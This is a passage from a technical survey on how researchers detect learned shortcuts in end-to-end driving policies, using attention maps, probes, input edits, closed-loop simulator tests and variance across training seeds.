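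They attribute the gap to two causes. The smaller one is that the simulator's images differ from the training images. They could largely correct for this by adjusting the network's image features. The larger cause is that training and open-loop scoring evaluate a whole four-second plan as if the car would follow it to the end. When driving, the car carries out only the start of each plan before it looks again and replans, while other cars react.

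Training a planner to improve an open-loop score can make its driving worse. DiffusionDriveV2 adds reinforcement learning on such a score to an earlier planner, DiffusionDrive, and outperforms it on NAVSIM. But in BridgeSim with reactive traffic, DiffusionDriveV2 had a driving score of 31.9, compared with 45.3 for DiffusionDrive. Yang and colleagues cite this work in their survey and recommend treating open-loop scores as supplementary rather than final evidence.

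### Attention and saliency maps

An attention map shows where a network could be getting its information. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, recognized that a highlighted region only potentially influences the steering, and added a check. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes the procedure:

1. Train a network with an attention layer to predict the steering angle from camera images.
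2. Sample points from the attention map and group them into clusters.
3. Draw an outline around each cluster and mask that area in the original image.
4. Run the network on the masked image and measure how much its prediction changes.

The explanation excludes regions that make no difference when masked. On 16 hours of driving from three datasets, the remaining regions included various features that human drivers also use. The evidence that a region matters comes from masking, which intervenes on the input. The map is used only to choose which regions to mask.

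Without such a check, a map may not even be a useful suggestion. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) describes adding ordinary visual attention to ChauffeurNet, Bansal and colleagues' planner, and calls the resulting maps "vague and verbose".

No map over image pixels can reveal reliance on a speed reading. In many driving networks, the speed enters through its own layers and joins the image features later. A simplified version of such a network is

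$$\hat{a} = g\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i x_i,\; v\Big), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

where $x_i$ are the features of image region $i$, $\alpha_i$ is the attention it receives, $v$ is the speed and $g$ computes the action $\hat{a}$. The attention weights always add up to one, so they show how attention is divided among the regions but not how much the image matters compared with the speed. If $g$ ignored its first input and used only $v$, the map could still highlight a traffic light.

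Some networks treat speed as another token, so its attention weight can be compared with those of the image regions. The weights are still hard to interpret when a token carries several kinds of information, as the state token did in Cultrera and colleagues' policy.

A map that highlights the car ahead doesn't show which property of the car the network uses. The network might respond to the car's distance, its brake lights, or the mere presence of a stationary car, which usually means the light is red. It might also use the car to work out where the lane goes. The map would look the same in every case, though each would lead to a different failure.

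Activation maps can look reassuring even when the driving is poor. In their 2019 paper, Codevilla and colleagues show maps in which their deeper network responds more selectively to traffic lights than an older, shallower one. In the training town, the deeper network still crossed 47 percent of lights on red, compared with 71 percent for the shallower network.

### Information that is present but unused

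A probe shows that information can be recovered from a network's features, which does not mean the network uses it. Suppose a network has two features, $s$ for its own speed and $h$ for a hazard, and computes its throttle as

$$\hat{a} = 1 \cdot s + 0 \cdot h$$

A probe could read the hazard from $h$ perfectly even if the hazard had no effect on the throttle. Alpamayo-1.5 behaved somewhat like this when it planned paths into obstacles that a probe could easily detect in the model's features.

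Correlations in the recordings also make probes ambiguous. Chuang and colleagues used a probe to measure how much information about the previous action each policy's features contained. But a driver's previous and current actions are nearly the same in most frames, so any policy that predicts the current action well must have features that also predict the previous one. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that a policy copies the previous action. Chuang and colleagues compared policies, which helps, but one policy could still score higher than another because it predicts the current action better.

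A failed probe is also inconclusive, because a simple probe can miss information that the network stores in a complicated form. A large probe may succeed by combining clues that the network never combines. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to intervene inside it, changing the relevant features and checking whether the action changes. Guo and colleagues made this kind of intervention when they set SparseDrive's object queries to zero.

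### Changing the inputs

Input interventions give the most direct evidence that a network depends on a cue, but researchers have to suspect the cue first. Gerstenecker and colleagues got their ideas for which cues to test from PlanT 2.0's failures on long routes. Researchers can search for cues systematically when the input is a short list of objects, but a camera image has too many properties to vary one by one.

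Changing one cue at a time can also miss cues that are each sufficient on their own. Suppose a planner waits if the light is red or the car ahead is stationary. In a queue at a red light, removing the car has no effect because the light is still red, and turning the light green has no effect because the car is still there. A researcher who made only these two changes could conclude that the planner uses neither cue. Changing both at once would show that it uses at least one, and testing each cue without the other would show that it uses both.

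The altered scene may also be unlike anything in the training data. Normal driving never produces a reported speed of zero alongside images from a moving car, or a busy street with most of its traffic deleted. If the plan changes, the network may have relied on the altered input, or it may behave unpredictably on inputs unlike its training data. Masking part of an image, as Kim and Canny did, has the same weakness because the masked patch is a new object in the scene.

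A control edit helps to separate these explanations. It should look as artificial as the edit under test but leave the right action unchanged. Theodoridis and colleagues used such edits in training, and Roelofs and colleagues used them in testing. If both edits change the plan by about the same amount, the researchers have probably measured the network's reaction to editing.

An intervention on a single frame also does not show how much the dependence affects driving. A small change in one plan may disappear when the planner updates its plan, or it may add up over successive updates, as it did when Nguyen and colleagues at Uber inserted a description of a stopped car into Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning.

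### Letting the policy drive

A closed-loop test measures what developers ultimately care about, but a failure can have many causes. A car that stays stopped at a green light may be using its own low speed as a cue to remain still, mistaking the green light for a red one, or running a controller that responds too weakly.

BridgeSim gives an example of poor driving that may have little to do with spurious cues. Without retraining DiffusionDriveV2, Zhao and colleagues adapted its image features to the simulator, changed how it chose among the paths it proposed, and had it keep its previous plan unless a new one scored higher. With these changes, its driving score rose from 31.9 to 54.0. The new selection rule used a map and estimates of other cars' speed and acceleration, but the network must already have been producing better paths than the ones it chose.

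Closed-loop tests also miss any cue that keeps working on the test routes. PlanT 2.0 reached high scores with several shortcuts intact because the benchmark scenes repeated the patterns it had learned. Rare failures are also hard to detect. A shortcut that causes a failure on one route in a hundred would lower the success rate on Bench2Drive's 220 routes by about 1 percentage point. If the outcomes on different routes are independent, a success rate near 50 percent has a standard error of 3.4 points, so a drop that small could not be distinguished from chance.

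Training adds further variation. The same network trained on the same data can turn out differently because its initial weights and the order of the training examples are random. In 2019, Codevilla and colleagues trained their policy 12 times with different random seeds. They also repeated this with an image network that had first learned to classify photographs from the ImageNet dataset. Their table reports the following "variance" of the success rate:

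| Traffic | Random initial weights | ImageNet pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 23% | 4% |
| Regular | 26% | 12% |
| Dense | 42% | 38% |

The unit is unclear. The paper's text describes the largest figure differently, as a success rate that can change by up to 42 percent. The figure cannot be the variance of a success rate expressed as a fraction, because that could not exceed about 0.27 for 12 runs. It is also unlikely to be a standard deviation of 42 percentage points, because nearly every run would then have to succeed on almost all routes or almost none.

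The "42%" is most plausibly a variance of 42 squared percentage points, or a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. With pretraining, the standard deviation would be 6.2 points in dense traffic and 2 points on empty streets. The variation would then be much smaller than "42%" suggests, but still larger than many of the differences between published methods. If the standard deviation were 6.5 points, picking the best of five training runs, as Codevilla and colleagues did for an older CARLA benchmark, would add about 7.5 points on average.

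The random seed can also change how a policy fails. Codevilla and colleagues compared two policies that differed only in their seed. One used more throttle and tended to rear-end other vehicles. The other crashed less but timed out more often because it tended to stop even when there was no danger. Examining only the first policy might have missed the inertia problem. Testing one trained network is therefore not enough to establish that a training method causes a shortcut or that a remedy removes it.

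Even a single trained network can get different results when the same test is repeated. The CARLA version used in 2019 was not fully repeatable, so Codevilla and colleagues ran each benchmark three times. In dense traffic in the new town and weather, the success rate of the policy with the speed branch had a standard deviation of 8 points across repetitions.

### Simulators and real roads

Most of the closed-loop evidence on learned shortcuts comes from simulators, mainly CARLA. DriveE2E is closer to real traffic because it recreates real intersections and takes other road users' movements from roadside sensors, but the policy still drives in CARLA. Evidence from real camera images, such as the work on ego status, is mostly open-loop.

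Simulated results can mislead because CARLA's repeated layouts can hide shortcuts, and unfamiliar graphics can make a network fail for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. In BridgeSim, the versions of UniAD and VAD trained on CARLA images scored 31.0 and 26.3, compared with 91.1 for the human drivers. The change in appearance probably explains part of that gap.

Aich and colleagues tested their error measures on small physical vehicles. Indoors, a small robot drove past traffic lights and moving toys, and the uncertainty-weighted error predicted its driving best on every measure. Outdoors, a radio-controlled car followed a longer route over uneven ground with three pedestrians crossing, and the unweighted error in steering and throttle correlated more strongly with the driving score than the weighted error did. These tests included real friction and lighting, but the vehicles were not in road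 traffic, and the researchers did not test for particular shortcuts.

Tests on full-size cars require safety drivers and permits, which Yang and colleagues say are difficult for most academic groups to obtain. Some developers report road tests, but their vehicles, sensors, scenarios and measures differ too much for easy comparison. Goff and colleagues' policy steered real cars on tens of thousands of trips. This shows that the policy can work on the road, but not which cues it uses there.

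A crash is even harder to interpret. Aich and colleagues mention a crash in which Tesla's Autopilot hit a truck as a reason to test without driving, but they do not attribute it to a learned shortcut. Even if vehicle logs showed that a car detected an obstacle and did not brake, the failure might have several possible causes. To trace it to a shortcut, an investigator would need the recorded sensor data and the exact version of the network that was driving. They could then replay the moments before the crash, change the suspected cue and check whether the car would have braked.
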